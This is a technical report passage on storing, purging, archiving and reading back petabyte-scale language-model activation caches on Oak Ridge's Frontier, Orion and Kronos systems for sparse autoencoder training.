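The closest precedent for a petabyte-scale activation harvest is the cosmological simulation in *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025), which ran on 9,000 Frontier nodes and wrote over 100 PB in 196 hours. It saved a 150 to 180 TB checkpoint after each of its 625 steps to allow restarts after failures. The nodes wrote to their internal drives first, and a background thread moved the finished files to Orion at 0.75 to 3.7 TB/s. At those speeds, moving a 33 PB activation cache would take about 2.5 to 12 hours.

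The paper also reports an effective bandwidth of 5.45 TB/s, which is above Orion's theoretical peak. This figure is the total data divided by the 5.1 hours the simulation spent on file access. The simulation spent most of that time writing to the internal drives, so 0.75 to 3.7 TB/s is a better guide to Orion's own bandwidth.

The run shows that one project can write 100 PB to Orion in about eight days, but the simulation deleted old checkpoints as it ran, so we can't conclude that a project can keep that much there. Only about 12 PB was scientific output.

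For smaller jobs, the network may limit write speed before the disks do. According to Atchley and colleagues, Frontier's compute nodes sit in 74 groups of 128, and Orion's servers sit in five more groups. A 50 GB/s connection joins each compute group to each storage group, so one compute group has 250 GB/s of direct bandwidth to Orion. The job scheduler tries to place a small job inside a single group. A 100-node job would then have about 2.5 GB/s per node, which is enough for Llama at a third of its ceiling but far short of 12 GB/s. Data can also travel through other groups, so the true limit is probably higher, but it will depend on what else is running.

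Other projects also use Orion's disks. *Utilization Trends and I/O Patterns in the Orion-Lustre Filesystem* (George, Hanley and colleagues, 2024) analysed logs from Darshan, a tool that records how programs use files. The logged jobs wrote 10 PB in the last three months of 2023. Darshan probably missed a good deal of the data written, but saving 33 PB of activations in one day would still be unusual on Orion.

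### Where Orion puts a 16 GiB shard

Lustre can stripe a file, which means splitting it into pieces and writing them to several OSTs in turn. In Brim's example, a 1 GiB file is split into 1 MiB pieces over eight OSTs, so each OST receives 128 pieces. Striping lets a large file use the bandwidth of many disks, but for a small file the overhead outweighs the benefit.

Orion's default layout changes as a file grows:

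- The first 256 KiB goes to the metadata tier.
- Everything from there up to 8 MiB goes to one flash OST.
- Everything from 8 MiB up to 128 GiB goes to one disk OST.
- Anything beyond 128 GiB goes to eight disk OSTs, in pieces of 1 MiB.

Hanley and colleagues chose these boundaries after studying the files on Oak Ridge's previous file system. They expected 70% of files to fit entirely in the metadata tier and another 18% to end on flash. The remaining 12% would reach the disks and account for more than 98% of the space. A program that opens a tiny file gets its contents directly from the metadata server, and large files use little of the scarce flash.

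Activation shards belong in the last group. The first 8 MiB of a 16 GiB shard is only 0.05% of the file, and the rest normally sits on a single disk OST. Shards of 10 GiB or 20 GiB are also normally stored almost entirely on one disk OST. Lustre reserves space for the data after the first 8 MiB in 16 GiB steps, and can continue on another OST if the first is nearly full.

A single shard therefore can't be written faster than one disk OST can write data, and each OST's share of Orion's peak write speed is about 5 GB/s. That is plenty for one process, since a stream from one layer at Goodfire's speed would use about 4% of it and take about 86 seconds to fill a 16 GiB shard.

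To use the whole disk tier, a job has to write many shards at the same time. The tier has 900 OSTs, so the job needs at least 900 open shards, and in practice several times as many. If Lustre placed files purely at random, 900 shards would leave about 330 OSTs idle, while some others would have three or four files each. With 1,000 nodes and eight writers per node, there would be 8,000 open shards, or about nine per OST, and hardly any OSTs would be idle.

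OLCF advises against manually striping files smaller than 512 GB, such as individual shards, over more OSTs to speed them up. It notes that striping brings little benefit when every process writes its own file. For larger files, it recommends eight OSTs from 512 GB and 16 from 1 TB, rising to 128 from 16 TB. A user who sets the striping manually must specify the disk tier, because otherwise the whole file goes to flash. OLCF provides a wrapper for the striping command that specifies the right tier automatically.

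Using one writer per shard, default settings, and shards of 10 to 20 GiB is the simplest choice for a harvest, and a good one. A 16 GiB shard holds 524,288 residual-stream vectors from Llama 3.1 405B, or about 1.2 million from DeepSeek-V3.

### Why the number of files matters

The easiest harvesting program to write would save one file for each sequence and layer. For 8 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048, that would produce about 490 million files across Llama's 126 layers. Storing the same 33 PB in 16 GiB shards would take about 1.9 million files.

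Each sequence file would be 64 MiB, close to the 70 MiB average that George and colleagues found when they surveyed Orion in March 2024. The file system held 2.97 billion files at the time, and the harvest would have increased that number by a sixth.

The default layout causes the problem by placing the first 8 MiB of every file on flash. That is an eighth of a 64 MiB file. The table shows the effect on a 33 PB cache.

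| File size | Number of files | Space on performance tier | Space on metadata tier | Time to create the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 MiB (one sequence, one layer) | 490 million | 4.0 PB | 129 TB | 5.3 hours |
| 1 GiB | 31 million | 250 TB | 8 TB | 20 minutes |
| 16 GiB | 1.9 million | 16 TB | 0.5 TB | 75 seconds |
| 128 GiB | 240,000 | 2 TB | 0.06 TB | 9 seconds |

With one file per sequence and layer, a single project would take up 35% of Orion's performance tier, which all users share. The files would also take up 129 TB of the 9.7 PB metadata tier. Orion assigns each project to one of 40 metadata servers, so these files would fill more than half of a server that has only about 240 TB and is shared with other projects.

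The last column uses a rate of about 25,700 files per second, which Mohr and colleagues measured with half of Frontier's nodes creating files in one shared directory. Using separate directories would probably be faster, and OLCF warns against having many nodes create large numbers of files in one directory. The gain would be limited, though, because all of a project's directories share the same metadata server. Frenza and colleagues say Oak Ridge is evaluating a feature that would spread a directory over several servers. Deleting the files would take slightly longer than creating them.

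Making files larger than about 16 GiB brings little further benefit and puts more data at risk, because a job that crashes may lose whatever it had written to its unfinished shards. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* puts the average time between interruptions at a few hours for the largest machines, so a long harvest will probably be interrupted at least once. At one layer's rate of 0.2 GB/s, a 16 GiB shard fills in a minute or two and can be redone quickly, but a 128 GiB shard would take more than eleven minutes to fill, and thousands would be open at the same time. Whatever the shard size, the program should keep a list of finished shards so that it can resume where it stopped.

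### What has gone wrong on Orion

When Mohr and colleagues presented Orion in 2023, they reported no problems up to then with its layout features. In *Orion User Update 2025*, Frenza (2025) told users that the year had begun badly because of a crowded performance tier with misplaced files, hardware failures, frequent and long failovers, and a bug in Lustre.

Files can end up on the wrong tier in several ways. Frenza and colleagues describe users who manually set poor striping parameters, and software libraries that choose a layout without accounting for Orion's different kinds of storage. The striping command can also send a file to flash when the user doesn't name a tier.

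An activation harvest could do this kind of damage quickly. Oak Ridge's monitoring raises an alert when flash OSTs pass 85% of their capacity. The remaining 15% of the tier is about 1.7 PB, which a job writing 1.5 TB/s to flash by mistake would fill in 19 minutes. Individual OSTs could fill sooner, since each holds only 25 TB. It would be wise to write a few test shards first and use Lustre's tools to check which tier they are on.

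Once the alert goes off, Oak Ridge staff look for the project responsible, usually by checking average file size first. They then rewrite its misplaced files to disk and may delete old ones. Rewriting a file changes its timestamps, which can delay the automatic purge of unused files. Frenza and colleagues describe keeping the tier under control as an ongoing battle.

Small files have also caused trouble on the metadata tier. Frenza and colleagues found that large numbers of small files and symbolic links, including links to files that no longer exist, can use up a metadata server's space and its capacity for further files. Since each project belongs to a single server, some servers fill much faster than others, and fixing this may require moving files between them. Activation shards are large enough to avoid this problem, but a pipeline could still cause it by writing many small files alongside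 them, such as an index for every document or a log for every process. Those records fit just as well inside the shards or in a few larger files.

The other faults of early 2025 were outside users' control. When a storage server fails, a partner takes over its drives, and programs that need those drives have to wait until it does. On Orion, these takeovers were frequent and slow. A change to the takeover software made them much faster, according to Frenza. Staff also changed the scans that look for failing disks and worked more closely with the manufacturer. The bug that left threads stuck inside Lustre required an outage to install a newer version, and its errors no longer appeared afterwards.

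A harvest is vulnerable to such delays because it writes to so many OSTs at once. A Frontier node has 512 GB of ordinary memory. If 200 GB of that is available as a buffer, a node saving one layer at Goodfire's speed can keep running the model through a pause in writing of about 17 minutes. A node saving all 61 layers at 12 GB/s would fill the buffer in 16 seconds and have to stop the model.

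## Quotas, purging and the Kronos archive at Oak Ridge

After a harvest, the project must store its shards until training no longer needs them. Orion has plenty of room, but OLCF deletes unused files there. The Kronos archive keeps files for as long as the project runs, but a project gets only 200 TB by default. A cache for one layer of a large model can roughly fit within these rules, but a cache of every layer needs special arrangements on Orion and is realistically too large for Kronos.

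### What the 50 TB limit means

A project has three kinds of directory on Orion, called work areas. Each member has a Member Work directory that only they can open by default. All members share Project Work. Users from other projects can read World Work, which export-controlled projects don't have. An activation cache usually belongs in Project Work, because several people will train on it. Putting it in World Work would let a second group studying the same model use the cache without rerunning the model.

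OLCF lists a quota of 50 TB for each of these areas, but says on the same page that project storage has no hard limit, that a project's request should give an upper limit, and that OLCF can change the available space later. OLCF explains this in its data management policy, which distinguishes hard quotas, enforced by the system, from soft quotas, which staff enforce by asking the project's principal investigator to delete data, if at all possible.

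The 50 TB figure is almost certainly a soft quota. *OLCF Storage and Orion Best Practices* (Parete-Koon and Hanley, 2023) shows Lustre's quota command reporting a quota and a limit of zero for a sample Orion account, which means that neither is set. Actual usage is consistent with this but is weaker evidence. When George and colleagues surveyed Orion in March 2024, 488 project directories held 193.65 PiB (218 PB), an average of about 450 TB per project. A project with seven members could reach that average without exceeding 50 TB in any one area.

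A project that expects to store 262 TB should therefore put that number in its request, and the agreed limit presumably replaces the 50 TB one. If the need comes up later, the project can email OLCF's help desk, and the Resource Utilization Council reviews such requests every week. Renaud (2025), in *OLCF Best Practices & New User Overview*, describes the exemptions as temporary. He advises users to apply well in advance and explain why the existing limit is a problem. An activation cache should be easier to justify than most data, since the project can calculate its size before writing any of it.

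If Orion is close to full, OLCF may ask even projects within their limits to shrink their directories before the files are old enough to purge. Orion was only 31% full in March 2024, so such a request was unlikely then, but a cache of tens of petabytes would be an obvious candidate for one.

Renaud told users in March 2025 that OLCF had no good tools for tracking usage on Orion or the archive. The standard command for adding up file sizes also misses any directories its user can't open. Frenza mentioned plans that year for a dashboard showing users the state of the file system. For activations, the harvesting program's list of finished shards will give the total.

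### Room for very large projects

Oak Ridge has planned for projects bigger than an 8-billion-token cache of Llama 3.1 405B's residual stream. In 2023, storage chief Dustin Leverman said one user's single Frontier job would generate 80 PB of data, according to OLCF's *Dustin Leverman ensures Frontier’s massive memory will be up to the job*. That is about 12% of Orion's capacity and 2.4 times the 33 PB needed to store the residual stream after each of the 126 layers.

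The user may have planned to delete much of the 80 PB along the way, as the cosmological simulation did with its old checkpoints. But Leverman said the centre needed ways to keep data of this kind available for verification and future study. According to the same article, files older than 90 days will move to an archive, but under the current rules OLCF deletes them, and users have to make any archive copies themselves.

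A 33 PB cache would take up about 5% of Orion. In March 2024, it would have increased the data stored there by 15% and been about 74 times the size of the average project. According to George and colleagues, all the fluid dynamics projects together held 22.46 PiB, or about 25 PB. Orion had room for many such caches, so the difficulty would be convincing OLCF to give one interpretability project more storage than all the fluid dynamics projects used.

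### How the purge works

OLCF purges Orion to keep space free for running jobs. Frenza and colleagues explain that the purge removes files whose access, modification and change times are all more than 90 days old. The access time records when someone last read the file, and the modification time records when its contents last changed. The change time records the last change to either the contents or the metadata, such as the file's owner or permissions. The purge leaves empty directories in place because a later job may expect to find them.

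Files become eligible for purging on a rolling basis rather than on a fixed day. In an example from OLCF, a file last used on 2 October 2024 becomes eligible for deletion on 1 January 2025, when it is 91 days old, and a file from 3 October becomes eligible one day later. The example shows dates from `ls -l`, which prints modification times. These are misleading for an activation cache because shards never change after the harvest, so a shard that a training job read yesterday still shows the harvest date. The command `ls -lu` shows when a file was last read. Users often ask for a list of files that are about to expire, but Parete-Koon and Hanley say that providing one is usually infeasible.

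The software that carries out the purge is PoliMOR, which Oak Ridge staff wrote because they found nothing suitable for a file system of up to 10 billion files. George, Brumgard and colleagues (2023), in *PoliMOR*, explain that Robinhood, the leading open-source alternative, keeps a database of every file. It works best when the whole database fits in memory, which is practical for millions of files but not for billions. PoliMOR has no such database. It consists of small programs, called agents, that pass messages to one another:

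1. Scan agents go through the directories and send out a message about each file, with its path, size, owner and timestamps.
2. Policy agents compare each message with the rules and put files that are due for deletion in a queue.
3. Purge agents take files from the queue, check their timestamps again and delete them.

The queues hold only about 10,000 messages, so that agents don't act on outdated information. On a small test cluster, three scan agents processed 10 million files within an hour and a half. At that rate, one pass over the 2.97 billion files that Orion held in March 2024 would take about 19 days. PoliMOR runs multiple agents on six of Orion's nodes, so a real pass is probably faster, but a file may still remain past its 90-day limit because no agent has reached it yet.

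Purge agents also leave a file alone if its timestamps differ from those the scan agents found. The scan agents use a quick lookup that puts less load on the file system, while the purge agents do a full check just before deleting. Mismatches are more common than Frenza and colleagues expected. One of the biggest causes is rewriting misplaced files, which updates their change time, but they have also found mismatches in old files that nobody had moved. Later passes delete some of these files, and a second copy of PoliMOR sweeps individual projects several times to catch others.

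Users can't count on such delays. Staff plan to have PoliMOR use the standard lookup throughout and to restore the old timestamps of files they move, which should fix much of the problem. They also purge individual projects by hand when the flash tier is too full and the project probably responsible has old files and no exemption. Frenza listed PoliMOR's purge agent among the solutions to Orion's troubles in early 2025, so the purge may now be stricter than it was when old files survived for months.

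The official way to keep unused files longer is a temporary exemption. Parete-Koon and Hanley say these exemptions are short and only granted for well-justified needs. A request should state how much data it covers, how long the exemption should last, and how the project plans to move the data off Orion.

### A calendar for one cache

Suppose a project writes a cache on day 0 and trains on it until day 40. On day 150 the project needs the cache again, perhaps because a reviewer asks for dictionaries at another sparsity level.

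| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The harvest reads the token files and writes the cache |
| 40 | The last training run finishes |
| 91 | The token files, and any shards that no job has read since the harvest, become eligible for deletion |
| 131 | Shards that a job last read on day 40 become eligible |
| 150 | The second round of training should start |

The cache is unprotected for at least 19 days, and parts of it for longer, because each shard has its own timestamps. If the last pass over the data ran from day 30 to day 40, the shards read at the start of that pass become eligible for purging on day 121. Test shards read only on day 10 become eligible on day 101. By day 150, the cache could be missing shards. For a single-site SAE, this only reduces the number of tokens. A cross-layer transcoder needs activations from every layer at each training step, so losing one shard from one layer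 makes the same tokens from all the other layers useless.

The token files are at risk of being purged before most of the cache, because the harvest reads them once and training never reads them. Harvesting scripts and settings in a work area are at the same risk. A project that keeps these files only on Orion may lose the ability to recreate its cache 40 days before it loses the cache.

The easiest way to close the gap is to run a job that reads every shard between day 60 and day 90, before any of them becomes eligible for deletion. This will keep the whole cache safe until day 150. Evaluating the finished dictionaries on the full cache would be a good reason to run such a job.

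If the project has no use for the cache during those months, it can request an exemption. Applying around day 80 would leave three weeks before the test shards become eligible, which is enough for the council's weekly review and some questions. The exemption should run a little past day 150 in case the second round starts late. Once the new training runs have read all the shards, the normal 90-day period starts again.

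If the project has enough space on Kronos, it can also copy the cache there and restore it to Orion shortly before day 150. The restored files get 90 more days on Orion. Some copying tools preserve a file's original modification time, but the new change time is enough to protect the file from purging. If the project doesn't have enough space on Kronos, it can run the second round earlier, or delete the cache on day 41 and run the model again when it needs the activations.

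### Touching files to keep them

The Unix command `touch` sets a file's timestamps to the current time without reading its contents. A script that ran it on every shard every 80 days could keep a cache on Orion indefinitely.

OLCF's data management policy has no rule about touching an idle cache. However, doing so goes against the purpose of OLCF's general instruction not to keep files in work areas for long, and to move them to longer-term storage as soon as nobody is actively using them.

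Other American centres explicitly forbid users from evading purges. NERSC, the Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, forbids running commands to get around its purge and suspends users who repeatedly try, possibly permanently. The Texas Advanced Computing Center purges files after ten days without access, and its *Scratch File System Purge Policy* prohibits deliberately changing access times by any method to avoid this. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives `touch` as its example of a forbidden trick. Staff there contact the user's manager and may suspend the account until the user and manager both promise that it won't happen again.

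Three comparable centres treat touching files only to avoid a purge as misconduct, so a project at Oak Ridge shouldn't assume that it is allowed. Asking for an exemption takes one email. Reading the cache for a real experiment is different, because the purge is meant only for files that aren't in use.

### The Kronos archive

Kronos is a nearline system with 134 PB of disk, meaning that it is slower than scratch storage but keeps all files on disk, so users don't have to wait for tape. It also copies files to tape automatically, but users never need to retrieve anything from there, according to OLCF's *Goodbye HPSS, Hello Kronos* (2024). The tape copies are there in case a disaster destroys the disks.

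Kronos replaced HPSS, a tape archive that Oak Ridge had run for decades. OLCF opened Kronos to early users on 31 July 2024, stopped accepting new data on HPSS a month later, and closed HPSS on 31 January 2025. It had warned users that it would permanently delete any data they left there. According to OLCF's *2024 Notable System Changes* (2024), users had archived over 160 PB on HPSS by then, which is more than Kronos can hold. OLCF's policy guide still lists the old HPSS directories, with 100 TB for each archive area, but those paths and quotas are obsolete.

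A project now has a total of 200 TB on Kronos for its private, shared and public archive directories. Miller (2024) states in *Kronos Nearline Storage System* that these quotas are enforced, unlike the listed limits on Orion. OLCF's sample output for checking the quota shows a limit of 196. The unit is probably the tebibyte, which would make the true limit about 215 TB, but a project should ask before planning on the extra 15 TB. Export-controlled projects get no space on Kronos.

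Projects can request more space, but OLCF has a limited amount to allocate. Miller puts its share of Kronos at 109 PB, with most of the rest going to an Air Force weather programme. If each of the 488 projects that had directories on Orion in March 2024 filled its 200 TB quota, they would use 98 PB. Most projects probably store far less than that, so a request for an extra 100 TB seems reasonable. A 33 PB cache, however, would take up 30% of OLCF's share.

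Leverman explains in OLCF's article that when users update a file on disk, the system also updates the tape copy. The tapes therefore protect against disk failure, but probably not against someone overwriting a good file with a bad one. Overwriting a file is easy with Globus, the transfer service OLCF recommends, because it replaces files of the same name without warning. Renaud tells users that Kronos has no backup of its own and that they should always keep a copy of important data at another site.

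### Moving a cache to Kronos and back

Frontier's compute nodes can't read Kronos, so shards must move between Kronos and Orion through the data transfer nodes, a small group of servers connected to both systems. OLCF lists a maximum speed of 200 GB/s for this route.

Kronos's disks are faster than that. In acceptance tests in April 2024, they wrote 450 GB/s and read 407 GB/s, according to Miller, so the limit is presumably in the transfer nodes or their network connections. A single Globus client reached 12 GB/s, which is a better guide to the speed one user will get. OLCF allows three active Globus transfers per user and eight across all users. If three transfers ran at 12 GB/s each, 33 PB would take nearly 11 days each way, compared with 46 hours at the maximum speed.

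The table compares some of the earlier size estimates with the limits and gives one-way copy times. All the caches store two bytes per value, and all but the smallest hold 8 billion tokens.

| Cache | Size | Compared with one 50 TB work area | Compared with the 200 TB archive quota | Copy at 200 GB/s | Copy at 12 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, one layer, 1 billion tokens | 33 TB | 66% | 16% | 3 minutes | 46 minutes |
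| DeepSeek-V3, one layer | 115 TB | 2.3 times | 57% | 10 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one layer | 262 TB | 5.2 times | 1.3 times | 22 minutes | 6 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, all layers | 7.0 PB | 140 times | 35 times | 10 hours | 7 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, all layers | 33 PB | 660 times | 165 times | 46 hours | 32 days |

The 33 TB cache fits everywhere without an exception. A cache of one DeepSeek-V3 layer needs a larger limit on Orion but fits in the archive. A cache of one Llama 3.1 405B layer needs an exception on either system, though it exceeds the archive quota by only 62 TB. The 23% compression that Goodfire achieved would reduce it to about 202 TB, still slightly over the quota. For the two all-layer caches, the quota is a much bigger problem than speed.

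Copying to tape takes longer than copying to disk. Miller reports that the tape system can take in about 2 PB a day if files are larger than 1 GB. At that rate, one layer of Llama 3.1 405B would take about three hours, and all the layers would take more than 16 days. During that time, some shards would exist on Kronos only on disk, so the project should keep the originals on Orion until the tape copy is complete, if the purge allows it.

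Shards of 16 GiB suit Kronos as they are. Combining them into one large archive file would be a mistake, because Kronos doesn't copy files above 45 TB to tape. OLCF recommends combining files only when there are thousands of them below 1 MB. Giving each layer its own directory lets the project archive, restore or delete one layer at a time. For Llama 3.1 405B, each directory would hold about 15,000 shards, well below the maximum of roughly 100,000 entries that Parete-Koon and Hanley recommend on Orion.

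### When the project ends

A project loses access to Frontier's compute nodes as soon as it ends. For the next 30 days, its members can still log in to the data transfer nodes and copy data out, which OLCF calls "Data Only" mode. Members who need access after that can ask for a temporary account extension. OLCF keeps the files on Kronos for 90 days after the end date and may then delete them. The usual purge continues on Orion, so a cache that had already been idle for two months when the project ended has only one month left.

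The connection to the project's next storage site will usually be much slower than the one between Orion and Kronos. At a steady 1 GB/s, moving 262 TB takes three days and moving 33 PB takes more than a year. A project could move about 2.6 PB in the 30 days. Renaud advises projects to decide early who will copy which data where, and warns that the copying will take longer than they think.

### What to archive instead

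Most projects need to archive only their training results and everything required to regenerate the activations, because the model can produce them again from the same text. The table gives sizes for a project that has cached all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B over 8 billion tokens.

| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Token IDs, at four bytes each | 32 GB |
| The model's weights, at two bytes each | 810 GB |
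| Mean and covariance of the activations at each layer | 135 GB |
| 100 trained dictionaries with a million entries each | 13 TB |
| One 16 GiB sample shard from each layer | 2.2 TB |
| Code, settings and the list of shards | A few GB at most |

All of this comes to about 16 TB, or 8% of the archive quota. One Globus client could copy it in less than half an hour.

Token IDs are safer to keep than raw text, because a later version of the tokenizer or text-cleaning code might split the same documents differently. The project should store them in their original order and mark where each document starts. The settings should include the exact model version, number format, recording sites and software versions. The weights are worth archiving too, unless the project is confident that that model version will remain available for download.

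Researchers need the mean and covariance of each layer's activations to rescale new activations in the same way as the old ones, and to calculate the share of variance a dictionary explains. A covariance matrix for a layer 16,384 values wide takes about 1.1 GB at four bytes per value, which is small enough for the project to keep one for every layer. It is best to compute the means and covariances during the harvest, because computing them later means reading the whole cache again.

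The sample shards let researchers check a repeated harvest. If the new activations differ from the stored ones by more than rounding error, something in the model or the software has changed. The dictionaries take up most of the space, but they are the main product of the work, and replacing a lost one would require both the activations and a new training run.

Code, settings and the shard list are small enough to keep a second copy in the project's home directory, which holds 50 GB and is not purged. OLCF takes hourly, daily and weekly snapshots of this directory, so a user who accidentally deletes a script can recover it.

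## Reading activations back fast enough to train on them

A harvest writes each activation once, as fast as the language model produces it. Training reads activations as fast as the dictionary can process them, often several times over because researchers repeat runs with different settings, and it works best when the activations arrive in random order. A single run with a large dictionary needs at most about a gigabyte per second on a Frontier node, a tiny fraction of what Orion can deliver. Small dictionaries, large sweeps and random access are much more demanding.

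### The read rate

SAE training reads a lot of data for the amount of computing it does, because the network is shallow and its inputs are long. Training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 2.4 trillion operations per token, or 600 billion per byte if token IDs take four bytes. Training an SAE with 131,072 entries on two-byte activations takes about 790,000 operations per byte, so it reads roughly 770,000 times as much data for the same amount of computing.

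The operation count comes from the two weight matrices. The encoder has d × M weights, and applying it to one activation takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2dM operations. The decoder takes another 2dM. The backward pass, which computes the weight adjustments, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is about 12dM. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, likewise describes training compute as proportional to the number of entries times the number of training steps.

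A device that sustains F operations per second gets through F / (12dM) activations per second. Each one takes up d × b bytes, so the device has to read

$$R = \frac{F}{12\,d\,M} \times d\,b = \frac{F\,b}{12\,M}$$

bytes per second. The width cancels because a wider activation takes proportionally more bytes and more arithmetic. An SAE for Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs the same read rate as one of the same size for DeepSeek-V3, although it gets through fewer tokens. Doubling the dictionary size halves the rate, since the device spends twice as long on each activation.

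We can check the formula against figures from Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues trained a dictionary of 131,072 entries for Gemma 2 9B on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, processing a batch every 45 milliseconds. Each batch has 4,096 activations of 14,336 bytes, so the chips took in 1.3 GB/s, which agrees with their statement that such a run needs more than 1 GiB/s. The formula gives nearly the same rate. Each chip is rated at 123 trillion operations per second, and they report using 50.8% of that, so F is about 500 trillion across the eight chips and R is 1.27 GB/s.

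### What a Frontier node needs

The eight GPU devices in a Frontier node together reach about 890 trillion 16-bit operations per second in benchmarks. The table uses that speed and two bytes per value. Real training will be slower. If it is as efficient as Gemma Scope's training was, it might run at about half that speed and need half the read rate.

| Dictionary size M | Read rate per node, dense training | Upper limit with sparse kernels | Nodes needed to use all of Orion's disk read speed, dense training |
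|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 9.1 GB/s | 54 GB/s | 610 |
| 131,072 | 1.13 GB/s | 6.8 GB/s | 4,900 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.14 GB/s | 0.85 GB/s | 39,000 |

Frontier has fewer than 10,000 nodes, so even if all of them were doing dense training of million-entry dictionaries, they wouldn't read activations fast enough to saturate Orion. With 16,384-entry dictionaries, a few hundred nodes would be enough to saturate it.

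The read rate per node doesn't depend on how the devices divide the work. With gradients and the optimizer's running averages, each weight takes about 16 bytes during training. A million-entry dictionary for a 7,168-wide model therefore needs about 240 GB, so the project has to spread it over several devices. These devices all need the same activations, but the node only has to read them once and can then share them internally.

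Transfers from ordinary memory to the accelerator can also hold up training. Lieberum and colleagues found that for small dictionaries these transfers took longer than the training step. They therefore gave each chip a different part of the batch, so that each received less data. For larger dictionaries they split the weights instead, because splitting the batch would have required the chips to exchange all their gradients after every step.

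Typically, at most a few hundred scores are non-zero for any activation, so dense training spends most of its time multiplying by zero. Sparse kernels are GPU routines that skip those multiplications. With them, only the encoder's forward pass still has to involve every entry, and it accounts for 2dM of the 12dM operations. Training could therefore run up to six times as fast and would need up to six times the read rate. The real gain will be smaller because GPUs fetch scattered weights less efficiently than they multiply large dense matrices.

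The effect is much larger for cross-layer transcoders. McDougall and colleagues explain that in dense training, the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers, and that sparse kernels made the growth roughly linear. In a 61-layer model, each entry writes to 31 layers on average. By the same counting as above, dense training of a cross-layer transcoder needs an eighth of the read rate of an SAE with the same number of entries per layer. If sparse kernels removed all the unnecessary work, the transcoder would need 12 times the SAE's dense rate. This is a theoretical upper limit, but a project that has sped up its transcoder training may still find that its old data loader is too slow.

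### How long one pass takes

The table converts these rates into times for caches that store two bytes per value. The first column of times is for reading at the peak speed of Orion's disks, 5.5 TB/s, and the second is for reading at 1% of that speed. The last column is for a single node training a dictionary of 131,072 entries at the benchmark speed.

| Cache | Size | At 5.5 TB/s | At 55 GB/s | One node at 1.13 GB/s |
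|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer, 3 billion tokens | 43 TB | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 11 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one layer, 8 billion tokens | 262 TB | 48 seconds | 79 minutes | 2.7 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, all layers, 8 billion tokens | 33 PB | 100 minutes | 1 week | 11 months |
| Gemma Scope 2, everything stored | 110 PB | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 3 years |

The first row is the size of Goodfire's harvest before compression, and the last uses the total from Google DeepMind (2025).

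No project will have the whole file system to itself, so 1% of the peak is a more useful planning figure than 100%. At that rate, one pass over 33 PB takes a week, which is tolerable, but five separate passes for five sparsity levels would take more than a month.

SAEs for different layers can train at the same time. If 126 nodes each trained one dictionary of 131,072 entries for a different layer of Llama 3.1 405B, they would all finish in about 2.7 days and together read 143 GB/s, or 2.6% of Orion's peak. Training five sparsity levels per layer in parallel would take 630 nodes and 713 GB/s, or 13% of the peak. That is a lot of a shared system's bandwidth for one project, and four fifths of the reads would be repeats, because all five runs for a layer read the same data.

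Such runs could also compete for individual disks. A 16 GiB shard sits almost entirely on one object storage target, whose share of the peak read speed is about 6 GB/s. Five runs that opened the same shards in the same order would need 5.7 GB/s from a single target while reading nothing from most of the others. Starting each run at a different shard avoids this.

### Why the order of the activations matters

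Tokens from the same document share a topic, language and style, and attention spreads this information across the text. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, cites earlier work showing that activations from different positions in one document tend to be highly correlated.

If documents are about 1,000 tokens long, a batch of 4,096 activations in their original order covers only about four of them. Each update then shifts the dictionary towards the topics of the few documents in its batch. Such a batch carries about as much information as a much smaller batch of independent activations, but takes as much computing as any other batch of 4,096. Because activations from the same document are correlated, a cache also has fewer independent examples than its size suggests, which is one reason Koriagin and colleagues don't guarantee how many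 activations are enough.

Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in buckets of a million, which removes most of this effect. Each bucket holds activations from about 1,000 documents of that length, so a batch drawn from it contains about four tokens from each document instead of about 1,000. The mixing is still imperfect because about 250 consecutive batches draw on the same 1,000 documents. After a perfect shuffle of billions of activations, nearly every token in a batch would come from a different document.

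Larger batches also help. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* trained its GPT-4 dictionaries on batches of 131,072 tokens with 64-token contexts, so even an unshuffled batch would have covered about 2,000 passages.

It is unclear how much any of this improves the finished dictionary. McDougall and colleagues kept the 2024 shuffling method for Gemma Scope 2 without reporting a comparison. Recent projects use buffers of similar or smaller size. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trains transcoders that divide a fixed number of active entries among the layers. Its buffer holds 163,840 groups of activations, with 512 random tokens taken from each sequence, so it mixes about 320 texts at a time. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe their batches as uniformly shuffled over the whole dataset, but in the appendix they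 describe using a buffer of a million tokens and consider the resulting shuffle reasonably uniform.

These choices worked well enough, but that doesn't show how much a better shuffle would help. Order may matter more for larger models, because their activations probably contain more information about the surrounding text and relatively less about the individual token. A project could test this before committing to a method for petabytes of data. One run over a billion activations of width 7,168 takes about three and a half hours on a Frontier node at the benchmark speed, so a project could compare no shuffle, buckets and a full shuffle within a day.

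### Why random reads are slow on Orion

The training program can get a perfect shuffle without changing the cache by picking vectors at random from all the shards, but this is extremely slow on hard disks. Before each read, the drive has to move its head and wait for the right part of the disk to come round. A typical drive manages only about 100 such reads per second, however little data each one returns.

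Orion's layout makes this worse. According to OLCF, the file system uses ZFS, storage software that spreads each block of data over several drives and verifies the whole block whenever a program reads any part of it. If the blocks are 1 MiB, a common setting for Lustre, a program that fetches one 14,336-byte vector reads 73 times as much data as it needs and occupies eleven drives.

With 47,700 drives, Orion could then serve about 430,000 random vectors per second. For vectors of width 7,168, that is about 6 GB/s, or 0.1% of Orion's peak. One node training a dictionary of 131,072 entries needs 79,000 vectors per second, so a single run would use almost a fifth of the disk tier's capacity for random reads. This is a rough estimate, and caching would help a little. OLCF publishes only peak transfer speeds for the disks, which don't measure random reads.

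Orion's flash tier has no moving parts and would handle random reads much better. But it isn't a realistic place to store a large cache, because all users share it and OLCF staff already struggle to keep it from filling up.

### Mixing activations with large reads

A project can avoid most random reads by shuffling the data at other stages. The quickest step is to shuffle the documents before the harvest. The text is thousands of times smaller than the activations, so this takes almost no time, and it prevents long stretches of the cache from containing only code or only one language.

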